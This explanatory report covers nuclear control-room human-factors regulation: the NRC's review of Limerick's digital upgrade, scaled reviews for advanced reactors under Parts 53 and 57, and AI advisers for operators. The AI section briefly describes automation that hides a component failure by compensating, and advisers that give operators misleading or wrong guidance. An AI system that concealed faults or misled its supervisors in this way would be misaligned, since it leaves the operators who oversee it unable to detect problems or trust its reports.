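In March 2024 Constellation said that operators' actions had changed only in a "tactical way". Operators would use different controls, but for the same purposes and with the same required response times. The regulator's staff accepted this and therefore treated the Level I criteria for new safety functions as not applicable.

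The time limits for three credited actions in the plant's risk model also stayed the same, so the NRC concluded that the actions' relative importance to risk had not changed. This does not show that operators are as likely to perform them correctly on a touchscreen as they were before. The NRC made its decision before Constellation had final estimates of risk and human error, which the company plans to finish when the design and human-factors work ends.

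The staffing question was whether the minimum crew could take on jobs that people used to do outside the control room. Constellation argued that the crew already had to direct those jobs by telephone and take reports on them, so doing them at a screen would add little mental work. The regulator's staff agreed, and the trial supported the argument. The staff also saw operators use automation to get through procedures faster, which in some trials let the operators reach later steps in time to prevent further disturbances.

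The new design automates more of the control of reactor pressure and water level. Operators can set a water level for the system to maintain, and they no longer have to stand at one part of the panel to control pressure. Staff accepted the reasons for this, mainly lower workload and a better view of the plant. Constellation noted in its analysis that operators would take a more supervisory role. The trial tested that role only weakly, but it showed that operators would need training for a failure of the protection system.

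Staff checked the displays for the instruments that operators need for required manual actions. Five readings are affected: the reactor's pressure and water level, the temperature and level of the suppression pool, and the pressure in the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor. Two displays show all five continuously. An operator can reach the display for any system in at most two actions. The invented pump start, which is three pages deep, would probably exceed that limit.

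The crew test was the least complete part of the evidence, because Level I calls for more than one crew and only the early trial had taken place. NRC staff accepted it because it was controlled much like a final test, and because a staged program still ends with one. They acknowledged that NRC guidance does not specifically address staged testing, but named IEEE 2411 among the standards that Constellation had used appropriately. This acceptance applies to one review and is not a general endorsement, but other owners can now cite it.

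Staff also examined the simulator's limitations. For example, some old handles appeared only as pictures on a touchscreen. Constellation had analyzed whether operators could work these unrealistically fast and concluded that the timing was similar. Staff saw little effect on the realism of the trials.

When Constellation's team reported on the trial in March 2023, the project had recorded 319 discrepancies, 26 of them from the trial itself, and 249 were still open. Many of the 319 were only desirable improvements, so the NRC did not treat the total as a sign of danger. Under its own priority scheme, Constellation must resolve any discrepancy that could affect safety or the plant's availability before the system goes into service. NRC staff expect the final crew test to confirm the fixes.

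The NRC concluded that the upgrade met the criteria in NUREG-1764 and did not compromise defense in depth. It added one license condition, which requires Constellation to finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before starting up with the new system. The condition does not cover the final crew test, although the licenses for the AP1000 reactors at Vogtle included a condition for that test. Limerick's final test is part of the program that the NRC reviewed, but an explicit condition would have made it harder for Constellation to start up after a disappointing result.

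### Actions that nobody listed

A reviewer can apply these criteria carefully to every action on an owner's list and still miss an important one that the owner left out. Owners have omitted actions before, and an omitted action is not assigned a level, tested with a crew or monitored.

The NRC responds partly by telling experienced reviewers to search the submission for missing actions. It also tells them to screen actions that appear unchanged, and to lower the level of review only after confirming that nothing about the action has changed. The NRC's generic lists of important actions end with broad entries meant to cover new actions that no risk model includes yet.

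A Level I review of a listed action can also reveal another that the owner overlooked. Reviewers check whether the new task would interfere with the crew's other duties, and whether revised procedures conflict with existing ones. The NRC points out that a display changed for one action may also be used for others that the owner did not mean to change. If the new screens in the pump example also replaced the controls for cooling the containment, the check on procedures should identify that second action.

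These checks still begin with documents the owner wrote. The Level I criteria on risk analysis cover harmful actions as well as omitted ones, but only in as much detail as the plant's existing risk model, so they have the same gaps.

Limerick is a better answer to the objection than the written guidance. Constellation's experts screened every control-room task, not just the actions they expected to change, and looked again for new important actions during the trials. They found no new important actions. NRC staff watched the scenarios, so they did not depend entirely on the owner's account of what operators would do.

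Few smaller changes will get that much attention. In a Level III review, the regulator normally checks the owner's analysis without observing a crew, and Level II criteria do not include the interviews with plant staff that are part of Level I. Adding interviews at Levels II and III would take little effort and would be useful, because the operators who use the equipment every day are most likely to know what else a change affects.

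## How reviews are scaled for new kinds of reactor

At Limerick, experts could search for missing human actions by screening a list of existing control-room tasks. The designer of a new kind of reactor has no such list, and may tell the NRC that safety does not depend on any human action. Some new designs have no control room. Since March 2026, NRC staff have had guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (DRO-ISG-2023-03), for deciding case by case how much human-factors review such a plant needs.

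### Why the older model fits poorly

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large reactors cooled by ordinary water and operated by a crew in a control room. In *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors*, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2021) examined eight small designs of four types. One type carries heat away in sealed tubes called heat pipes, two use gas as coolant, and one uses molten salt. The researchers found five subjects that existing NRC reviews covered only partly: identifying important human actions, autonomous operation, staffing, interfaces, and remote operation.

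A factory might build such a reactor and truck it to its site. The reactor might run for years without refueling, and workers might replace a faulty module instead of repairing it. It might supply heat to a chemical plant as well as generate electricity, which would give operators extra work. They might control it from a simple panel or from a desk hundreds of miles away.

Reviewers who applied NUREG-0711 in full to this plant could make two mistakes. They could ask for elaborate crew tests even though the operators have almost nothing to do in an accident. They could also spend so long on the control desk that they overlooked the technician who comes every few months to work on the equipment. The NRC gives both reasons for the new guidance. The second reason is stronger because it concerns safety, not only cost.

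### What Part 53 requires

Part 53 is a licensing framework for commercial reactors of any technology. The proposed version drew 152 submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026). The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026 (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026).

The human-factors requirements are in Section 53.730 of the eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. They apply to anyone who seeks or holds an operating or combined license under Part 53.

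| Subject | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| Design principles | State-of-the-art human factors engineering wherever people are expected to carry out safety or emergency functions or keep them available |
| Displays and controls | Safety readings and trends, warnings that a safety system is bypassed, direct signs of equipment status, leak and radiation monitoring, and a way for licensed operators to shut the reactor down |
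| Concept of operations | A description of the plant's goals, who or what does each job, staffing, and how people will handle normal running, emergencies, maintenance and testing |
| Functions | An analysis of how the plant meets its safety functions, and an assignment of each one to people, automation, equipment or the reactor's own physics |
| Operating experience | A program for learning from it during construction and operation |
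| Staffing | A plan that the NRC must approve |
| Training | Programs for training and examining operators and keeping them proficient |

The older rule in Part 50 requires state-of-the-art human-factors principles in the control room. Part 53 extends them to every place where people do work that safety depends on, such as a yard where a technician tests a cooling valve. The rule also requires a direct indication of whether a relief valve is open or closed, which the Three Mile Island crew did not have.

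Section 53.730 doesn't name task analysis, verification or crew tests. Under the NRC's guidance, applicants don't have to carry out the particular activities in NUREG-0711. The amount of testing therefore depends largely on what a plant's designer thinks will persuade the NRC and on what reviewers ask to see.

Much as at older plants, the staffing plan must ensure that someone who knows the plant and has an engineering degree or a professional engineer's license is available to the people on shift in all conditions, in case they meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, once the NRC approves the plan, the owner must follow it until the reactor has permanently closed and its fuel has been removed, although the regulations provide a way to change it.

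### Self-reliant and interaction-dependent plants

Part 53 divides plants into two classes according to whether safety depends on what operators do in an accident. To be a self-reliant-mitigation facility, a plant must meet five criteria, listed in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without credit for any human action to mitigate an accident.
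2. The risk analysis reaches the same result for all the events it covers.
3. The function allocation does not rely on a credited human action for any safety function.
4. No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would credibly require someone to operate them by hand.
5. Defense in depth does not need any important human action.

Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the license, according to eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*.

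An interaction-dependent plant needs individually licensed operators, and human-factors analyses must support the number on each shift. A self-reliant plant can use "generally licensed" operators, who are licensed by the regulation itself once they qualify through the owner's NRC-approved program. Someone must still continually monitor every fueled reactor. The operators must also be able to receive plant data, send out workers promptly, start their part of the emergency plan, and shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are.

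The criterion on human error is the hardest to meet. A plant with automatic emergency pumps that operators can switch off, as at Three Mile Island, would satisfy a rule that only required it to be safe without operator action, but it would probably fail this criterion because operators could credibly switch off a pump by mistake. The designer would have to add an engineered protection against that error or rely on something nobody can switch off, such as the tendency of some fuels to slow the nuclear reaction as they heat up.

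The word "credible" is open to interpretation, as it is in the time tests for credited actions. A designer who cannot imagine how anyone would block an air duct will conclude that blocking it is not a credible error.

### Five steps to a review plan

NRC staff should draw up the review plan while they check whether an application is complete enough to review. They can start learning about the design earlier, in meetings with the applicant, but they must base the plan on formally submitted documents. The guidance is written for Part 53, but staff may also use it for small or non-water reactors under Parts 50 and 52.

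Reviewers begin with characterization, in which they build a picture of how the plant will run. They collect the concept of operations, the safety analyses, the list of important human actions (including those of maintenance and emergency workers), the human-factors work that the applicant has done or plans, and any requests for exemptions. An earlier model of a concept of operations had six parts but no separate one for tests and inspections. The NRC added one so that nobody could assume the subject was optional.

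**Targeting.** Reviewers pick the plant features that may deserve attention, based on how important each is to risk and safety and how uncertain it is, for example because nobody has operated anything similar. They must include any feature for which the applicant wants an exemption.

In the screening step, for each feature, reviewers choose which of the applicant's human-factors activities to examine, such as a task analysis or a crew test. Every review of an operating or combined license covers the function allocation, the staffing plan and the treatment of human actions, unless the rules behind them do not apply. If the applicant says that no human action is important, reviewers have to check that its method for deciding this was sound. The check covers the risk analysis and actions that the plant might need for defense in depth, backup safety systems or a safe shutdown.

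Reviewers then choose which standards to apply, a step called grading. For example, they might judge on-screen procedures against an IEEE guide for such procedures and use NUREG-0711 to review how the applicant tested them. If the NRC has endorsed a standard that the applicant used, reviewers can concentrate on whether the applicant followed it. Otherwise they have to decide whether the standard itself is good enough.

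The assembly step produces the finished review plan, which lists what reviewers will read and what they will watch, with the standards, staff and dates for each item. Reviewers can drop features that would only repeat the same evidence, as long as the rest still supports a safety judgment. Managers approve the plan and review any substantive change to it, which must be justified.

Two hypothetical microreactors show how much the results of the steps can differ. Reactor A heats a remote mine, and operators monitor it from a center 600 miles away. If it overheats, the nuclear reaction dies down on its own, and air flowing through ducts around the vessel carries off the remaining heat. Its owner claims no credited human actions. Reactor B is similar, but after one kind of leak, a technician who lives nearby has to open an air damper by hand within two hours.

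| Step | Reactor A | Reactor B |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | No credited actions; technicians clean the air ducts four times a year | One credited action, outside any control room |
| Targeting | Duct cleaning, the data link, remote shutdown | The damper, the call to the technician, the journey |
| Screening | Function allocation, staffing plan, and the method behind "no important human actions" | The same subjects, plus task analysis, time estimates and trials |
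| Grading | Display guidelines for the remote desk; selected parts of NUREG-0711 for maintenance | The NRC's time test for credited actions; guidelines for local controls |
| Assembly | Mostly documents, with one visit to watch the cleaning and a test of remote shutdown | Documents, and observed trials at the damper with the real technicians |

For Reactor B, suppose that the remote operator needs 5 minutes to notice the leak and 10 to diagnose it and call. The technician drives for 45 minutes and takes 10 to open the damper. Allow 20 minutes to recover from opening the wrong one. The total is

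5 + 10 + 45 + 10 + 20 = 90 minutes,

which leaves half an hour. If a snowstorm doubles the drive, the total is 135 minutes, and the action fails. A crew test at the remote desk would never show this, because the operator's part takes 15 minutes in any weather. The owner could post the technician at the mine or fit a motor to the damper. A motor alone would not make the plant self-reliant, since somebody might still have to open the damper by hand if the motor failed.

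Reactor A looks simpler. Suppose the owner's analysis puts the chance that the air cooling fails when needed at one in ten million, because nothing in it moves. But technicians cover the air inlets while they clean, and say that once in a thousand visits they leave the covers on until the next visit. The reactor then spends a thousandth of its life without air cooling, so the chance of failure is

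0.001, or one in a thousand,

which is 10,000 times the owner's figure. If a temperature reading led the remote operator to discover the covers within a day, the chance would fall to

0.001 × 1/91 = about one in 90,000.

That is still about a hundred times the owner's figure, and the plant would now depend on an operator noticing something. A better fix is an interlock that shuts the reactor down while the covers are on, or a vessel that stays cool enough even with the inlets blocked. Either might meet the criterion on human error. But reviewers would ask about the covers only if the maintenance description mentioned them or someone watched the cleaning.

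### One crew for several reactors

NuScale Power set the main American precedent for a smaller crew. Its plant runs up to 12 small water-cooled reactor modules from one control room. The NRC's table of minimum crews in Part 50 has no entry for running more than two reactors from one control room, so the company had to justify its own crew size.

NuScale tested crews on a simulator with problems on several modules at once. It assessed whether crews finished their tasks in time, how heavy they found the workload and how well they understood the state of the plant. The NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators per shift for all 12 modules, and this minimum became part of the design's certification. NuScale then tested crews of three, and the NRC approved that as the minimum in 2021.

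NuScale's design made the smaller crew easier to accept. Its analysis of design-basis accidents does not rely on operators to act, so a slow crew does less harm than it would at an older plant. Without that feature, simulator trials with a few crews would be weak evidence for halving the minimum staffing. Under the NRC's new guidance, reviewers consider whether an applicant proposing a new staffing model has run this kind of trial or plans to.

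The scenarios for such a test need some thought. Suppose each of 12 modules shuts down unexpectedly once a year, at random. Another module would follow within a day about

12 × 11/365 = 0.36 times a year,

or once in three years. Crews can probably manage that. A failure of the electrical grid, or a software defect that all the modules share, could affect all 12 in the same minute. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, list identical modules and dependence between units among the problems that risk analysts have to solve for these plants. Several similar reactors also make it possible to do the right thing to the wrong one, an error that a single-reactor simulator cannot produce.

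### Remote and autonomous operation

NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists one letter on remote operation, where operators are far away (RIL 2026-01, April 13), and one on autonomous operation, where they have little to do (RIL 2026-02, May 1). A third, on function allocation, had no date as of late August.

The letter on remote operation covers plants run from a central facility and plants whose duties are split between on-site and off-site staff. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, it identifies the main human-factors challenges as a basis for future guidance. The letter on autonomous operation defines "autonomy" and "autonomous operations", then considers how higher levels of autonomy affect the guidance that reviewers need. Both are preparatory studies, and the NRC still has no acceptance criteria written specifically for remote control centers.

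Morrow and Hughes Green describe the practical difficulties of operating a reactor remotely. Operators who are not at the plant cannot hear a pump change pitch or feel a vibration, so they know only what the displays show. The communication system has to work through emergencies, cyberattacks and poor connections. If people in two places share responsibility without clear authority, they may hesitate or give conflicting orders. Morrow and Hughes Green also distinguish designs in which an operator may have to step in from those in which the operator can do little more than shut the reactor down.

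Even the simple shutdown button raises a question at a distance. A data link that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for

0.001 × 8,760 = about 9 hours a year,

and for those hours a remote operator cannot do what Part 53 requires, which is to start a shutdown immediately. The designer could make the reactor shut itself down whenever the link fails. The mine would then lose its heat each time, so the owner would want a delay before the shutdown, and reviewers would have to decide how long a reactor may run with nobody able to stop it. The outages will not fall at random either. The storm that cuts the link may also block the technician's road.

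### When core damage is the wrong measure

NUREG-1764, the NRC's method for ranking changed human actions, relies on the frequency of core damage and of large early releases. Park and colleagues warn that these measures may not apply to advanced reactors, or may not be the main results in licensing them. In some molten-salt designs the fuel is already dissolved in the liquid, so there is no solid core to melt. Risk Achievement Worth, the factor by which risk rises if an action always fails, would then be

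0 ÷ 0,

which has no value, however much the plant depended on the action. An operator who mishandled a tank of radioactive gas drawn off the salt could cause a release without any core damage.

The thresholds are a problem even where core damage is possible. Suppose a small reactor has a core damage frequency of 0.1 per million reactor-years, which would rise to 5 per million if operators always failed at one task. The task's Risk Achievement Worth is 50, which is high, but the NRC's chart begins to call for a moderate review only at roughly 10 per million. Almost every action at such a plant would start at the minimal level of review. That may be right for core damage, but the chart would give a routine task the same rank as the plant's only credited action.

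Some applicants may have no such figures, because Part 53 lets them use other systematic evaluations of risk instead of a probabilistic risk assessment, or combine the two.

Park and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory also criticize the method as it applies to today's plants. In a pilot of a fast-track process for very low-risk license changes, NUREG-1764 gave far more conservative results than the other risk assessments. They add that it can miss actions that are critical to safety but have low importance values, such as returning a valve to its proper position after a test, or calibrating an instrument. The method can overrate a well-understood control-room action and underrate a maintenance slip, which is the bigger concern for a passive plant.

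The laboratory is working with the NRC on a replacement. The project aims to find risk methods that suit new designs and to build a technical basis for deciding how detailed a review each changed action needs. The 2025 paper surveys the literature and does not propose a new method. One of the documents under study is NEI 18-04, an industry method for non-water reactors that compares how often an event would happen with the radiation dose it would cause. A ranking based on dose could cover the gas tank as well as the core.

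New measures will not solve the shortage of data. Park and colleagues note that human reliability figures from existing plants may not apply to new ones, where tasks could be much easier or much harder.

### Part 57 and reactors in large numbers

The NRC wants an even faster licensing route for the smallest plants. On May 1 it published the proposed Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and took comments until June 15. The final rule was due on November 23, but as of early December Part 57 still appears to be a proposal.

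NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation as features applicants could include, and adjusts staffing and qualification rules to the smaller role that operators may have. The agency thinks it could issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months of accepting a good application. It estimates that the rule would save the industry and the NRC $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate.

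Part 57 would keep a division like the one in Part 53. Its section headings in the Federal Register (2026) include human-factors requirements, generally licensed operators, and separate licensing for "operator-dependent facilities". According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

The proposal would also make it easier to build copies of a plant, because matters that the NRC resolved for one plant would stay settled for later plants of the same kind. This would save a great deal of repeated work, but if the first review missed a human role, the later ones would probably miss it too.

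### What a smaller review could miss

The case for scaling is strong when the hazard is small. A microreactor holds far less radioactive material than a large plant, and if physics alone keeps its fuel intact, reviewers would learn little from crew tests of emergency procedures. NRC staff have limited time, and reviewing a control room that hardly matters to safety takes them away from other work. The strict criteria for self-reliant plants also give designers a reason to eliminate the need for human action, which protects people better than training operators to do a difficult job.

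Omitting a human action is more dangerous here than in reviews of existing plants, because the applicant's description also shapes which subjects reviewers examine. An applicant who leaves the duct covers out of the concept of operations also unintentionally leaves them out of targeting, screening and every later step. The NRC's instruction to verify a claim of "no important human actions" helps, but it calls for checking the applicant's method rather than searching for omitted actions.

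For a large water-cooled plant, applicants have to show that they followed the NRC's guidance or justify another approach. In the scaled process, reviewers instead treat that guidance as a resource and can omit what they judge not to apply, as O'Hara and colleagues explain in their 2021 report. Reviewers need experience to use this freedom well, because they have to know which criteria are safe to drop. At a hearing in May, senators questioned the NRC about the potential for "skipped steps", FedScoop reported.

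The uncertainty criterion is the best safeguard in the guidance because it makes a novel feature a candidate for review even if the calculated risk is low. If reviewers applied it seriously, the first plant of any kind would get a fairly broad review, and later plants of that kind could get narrower ones.

Numbers favor the same approach. With four cleanings a year and one error in a thousand, a single Reactor A would have its covers left on about once in 250 years, and its owner would probably never see it happen. A hundred copies would have 400 cleanings a year and

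400 × 0.001 = 0.4 errors a year,

or one every two and a half years. The fleet would discover the problem that the review missed, as long as owners reported such errors to each other and the NRC was willing to reopen a settled question.

Reviewers could find some of these errors sooner by watching ordinary technicians service the first unit and asking them what tends to go wrong. The guidance already allows direct observation. Applicants may now reuse safety data from government demonstration reactors, and reviewers could watch the work at those reactors before any commercial copy exists. However, the people who service a demonstration reactor are likely to be the engineers who built it, and they are the least likely to make mistakes such as leaving the covers on.

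## AI that advises or acts for operators

An operator who watches several reactors at once, or one reactor from hundreds of miles away, has more data to follow and fewer colleagues to ask. Machine-learning software could help by sorting alarms, finding the right procedure or suggesting what has gone wrong. It could also give wrong advice that looks correct. Regulators wrote their control-room standards with ordinary automation in mind and are still working out how far those standards apply to AI.

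### From fixed rules to software that decides

Automation in today's plants follows rules that engineers wrote. A semi-automatic sump switchover, for example, opens the sump valves when the water in the storage tank falls to a set level. Operators can learn this logic and predict what the system will do. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from training data, so nobody can look up the rule it will apply in a particular accident. "AI" covers both small programs that recognize the vibration of a failing pump and the large language models behind chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary prose.

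For safety, it matters most how much of the decision the software takes over.

| Type of system | What it does | At the sump switchover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Follows rules that engineers wrote and can check | Opens the sump valves when the tank reaches a set level |
| AI that informs | Finds, sorts or summarizes information | Lists the low-level alarm above 150 less urgent ones |
| AI that recommends | Proposes a diagnosis or an action for a person to accept or reject | Diagnoses a pipe break and proposes switching now |
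| AI that acts | Carries out its own decision, with or without a supervisor | Chooses the moment and moves the valves |

Informing operators is hard to separate from advising them. An AI that ranks the low-level alarm 140th, for example, has in effect advised the crew to ignore it.

Bye manages the Halden project, an international program based in Norway that has studied operators in simulators for decades. His *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) instead draws the line at the control loop, meaning everything that directly affects the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. Maintenance engineers are outside the loop and usually have time to check the software's output. But the same software can move into the loop. For example, a tool that searches old event reports for engineers becomes an operational adviser if operators consult it during an accident.

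Bye also distinguishes trained machine-learning programs from language models. Testers can confirm to some extent that a trained machine-learning program gives the same output for the same input, and can then treat it much like other software. A language model can hallucinate, producing a fluent statement with no basis. He notes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

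### What plants use in 2026

Most AI in US plants gives people information and sits outside the control loop. In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, available to the whole US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that it helps plants search huge collections of documents and that three industry organizations helped the company develop and validate it. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) identifies them as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Plants piloted the assistant for six months, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and early users include Constellation, which owns Limerick. By October most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer of AI tools, according to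 an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

Atomic Canyon's first customer was the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that the company began in 2023 by downloading about 53 million pages of public NRC documents. Westinghouse (2025) lists uses for AI in construction, fuel manufacturing and reloading, license documents, safety and security, knowledge management and staff training. Operators encounter AI more directly in training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding it to plant simulators.

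Researchers have proposed systems that would recommend actions to operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a reactor test rig in which a language model receives live sensor data along with the operator's question. One sample question asks the model to analyze the temperatures and advise whether raising reactor power is safe. *NuHF-Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent that supports operators as they follow procedures on digital screens. The paper reports that, on a realistic simulator, the agent anticipated when the interface would mentally overload operators and held back unsafe recommendations. These results don't show whether crews would catch any unsafe recommendations the agent let through.

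As of early December 2026, no nuclear regulator appears to have approved AI for a safety function in a control room. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues found in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that US plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety. In July 2026 Bye still judged that emergency shutdown systems did not seem ready for AI. He sees more promise where engineers can confine an AI to limited inputs and outputs. His example is a trained controller that keeps a tank's level steady at a chemical plant where a conventional controller was unsuitable.

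### What operators do when the advice is wrong

The most relevant nuclear experiment, described in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020), tested a computerized procedure system like the AP1000's and did not involve AI. The software compares each step of a procedure with plant data, and shows a green check mark if the plant meets the step's condition and a red X if it does not. Researchers made it show incorrect marks of both kinds. Participants noticed the incorrect red X's but not the incorrect green check marks.

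This is probably because a false X interrupts the work and leads people to investigate, while a false check mark lets them carry on. An AI adviser's errors would probably follow the same pattern. If it wrongly reported that the sump valves were shut, an operator would go to open them and discover the error, but if it wrongly reported that they were open, nobody would have a reason to check.

Those participants were not licensed operators. In a follow-up on a working plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and caught the false check marks. The plant's written rules for conducting operations require this, and crews train in it. The result is encouraging, but Bye asks how checking everything affects workload. He also cites research in which computerized procedures added to the shift supervisor's workload because the supervisor had to confirm so many steps.

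Other experiments have tested the prediction that more automation makes people worse at coping when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack model, because taller trees fall harder. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalyzed four Halden studies and mostly did not find this pattern.

- In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts identified 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the plant, but further analysis did not bear out the expected loss of performance.
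- In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. The amount of automation had no measurable effect on how people handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload.
- A second experiment that year, with licensed operators at Halden, also failed to match the model.
- In the remaining study, from 1998, the researchers tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were. Depending on the formula, almost any ranking was possible.

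Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later argued that evidence for the trade-off appears weak in complex work. Their results count against assuming that every step toward automation makes crews less able to cope. But the French experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Its participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. The studies also mainly tested what people do when automation fails and they have to take over. An adviser that keeps running and gives a wrong answer is a different problem, because the crew gets no signal to take over.

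Halden researchers are now studying failures closer to this type. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes trials in which individual operators supervise a simulated small reactor. In one type of scenario, the automation does not detect that a component has failed, and it hides the failure by compensating to meet its goal. Skraaning also lists misleading support to operators as a way automation can fail. In the earlier stuck-sensor scenario, an adviser that read only the averaged tank level would fail this way, because it would wrongly confirm that the tank was a third full as it ran dry.

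Evidence on operators who use diagnostic aids is more favorable but limited. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear operators. When a support system helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, they made fewer wrong decisions and reported less mental workload. They also preferred having the system. A mostly accurate aid should reduce errors overall, so this result is little evidence of how people perform in the few cases when the aid is wrong.

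Licensed crews are scarce, which is one reason for the gaps. According to OECD NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one licensed crew took part in studies in Halden's laboratory in 2022 and seven in 2023. Morrow and Hughes Green describe the NRC's test facility, which uses Rancor, a simplified simulator that Idaho National Laboratory developed. Simplified simulators make it practical to test more people, but on easier tasks.

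### Evidence from medicine, aviation and the military

Most direct measurements of how bad advice affects people come from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to act on wrong advice.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarizes two medical studies of automated advice. In a randomized study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice produced no statistically significant improvement. In a study of heart tracings, trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent when researchers deliberately made the software's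 readings wrong.

A rough calculation shows why average performance is a poor test of an adviser. Suppose that operators gain 2.9 points from good advice and lose 11.3 points from bad advice, and that the advice is bad in one case out of ten. The average effect is

0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = +1.5 points,

so the adviser looks useful. It would keep looking useful until about one case in five was bad. A plant has particular reason to worry about this, because an AI is most likely to be wrong in accidents unlike its training data, and those are also the accidents for which the procedures fit worst.

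These numbers may apply less to nuclear operators than to average users, because training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy are better calibrated in their views of AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. Licensed operators, who train constantly and work to strict rules, probably resemble the military group more. But Stein also describes airline pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in a simulator. He concludes that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. Training reduces it further when people experience deliberate failures of the automation instead of only hearing that failures are possible.

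Designers can also show operators the reasons for a recommendation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of novices managing uncrewed vehicles, showing the reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but showing how confident the system was did not. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that most studies also found that transparency helps, but some found no benefit, and at least one found that people simply agreed with the machine more.

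It probably matters whether an AI's explanation gives control room operators something to check. "Tank nearly empty, because the pumps have drawn 6,000 gallons a minute for 19 minutes" lets them compare the level reading with the flow meter and the clock, while "Tank nearly empty, 93 percent confident" gives them nothing similar to check.

### What regulators have published

The main joint statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published in September 2024 by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It sets out principles but no requirements or formal guidance. One case it considers is a plant owner who wants to use AI in the control room to help operators decide. The regulators write that there are "no specific standards relating to this". They would expect the owner to find the existing standards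 that fit best, such as those for control rooms and software, identify where AI falls outside them, and deal with the remaining risk. The owner could do that with other AI techniques or with conventional systems that existing standards fully cover.

The regulators are concerned that operators may trust AI too little or too much. Operators trust their current gauges because these are predictable, and because an odd reading is usually easy to spot by checking another instrument. They can even memorize the circuit logic. Many AI systems cannot be understood this way, so operators may second-guess good advice, or may come to assume that the system is always right and stop being an effective backup. The regulators therefore want owners to plan how a person or the AI recognizes that someone must step in, how control passes to the person, and when it returns to the AI.

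They also state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They propose getting reliability from the surrounding design, in which conventional equipment can limit the AI to safe outputs. They would prefer the owner to use simpler technology if it would do the job.

In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its rules, begun in June 2023. According to the NRC, the review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clearer guidance. The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the review, found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International describes two categories that concern operators.

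One issue concerns guides that assume a person will do a task that software might now do. The other concerns training and human factors. The reviewers found it unclear whether training should cover only the controls people still use if AI takes over some of the operators' work, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control to operators in special circumstances. At least while operators remain the backup, training should fairly clearly also cover the tasks AI does, because operators cannot take over a task they no longer train on.

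Follow-up has been slow. An NRC working group spent 2025 considering the institute's recommendations, which included a pilot program and guidance on testing AI for rare events. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the group preferred new topic-specific guidance documents to new regulations or reliance on general AI standards. He also acknowledges that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. In March 2026 an NRC psychologist spoke about AI in plant operations at the agency's annual conference, in a session listed in NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*. A new paper with the French and German authorities will cover software that helps regulators analyze text such as event reports. None of this work sets acceptance criteria for an AI adviser in a control room.

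Since autumn 2026, the NRC has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order of September 29. Both terms refer to the same technologies, according to the agency's *Super Intelligence* page.

### Would the existing crew tests be enough?

Bye argues that the requirements for validating a control room should not depend on the technology inside it. An owner would then put an AI adviser through the crew tests in NUREG-0711 like any other new display. This is a reasonable starting point, because crew tests judge what people and equipment achieve together and do not require anyone to understand how the software reaches its answers. But a good result is evidence about later operation only if all of the following hold:

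- The software in the test is the software that will run in the plant.
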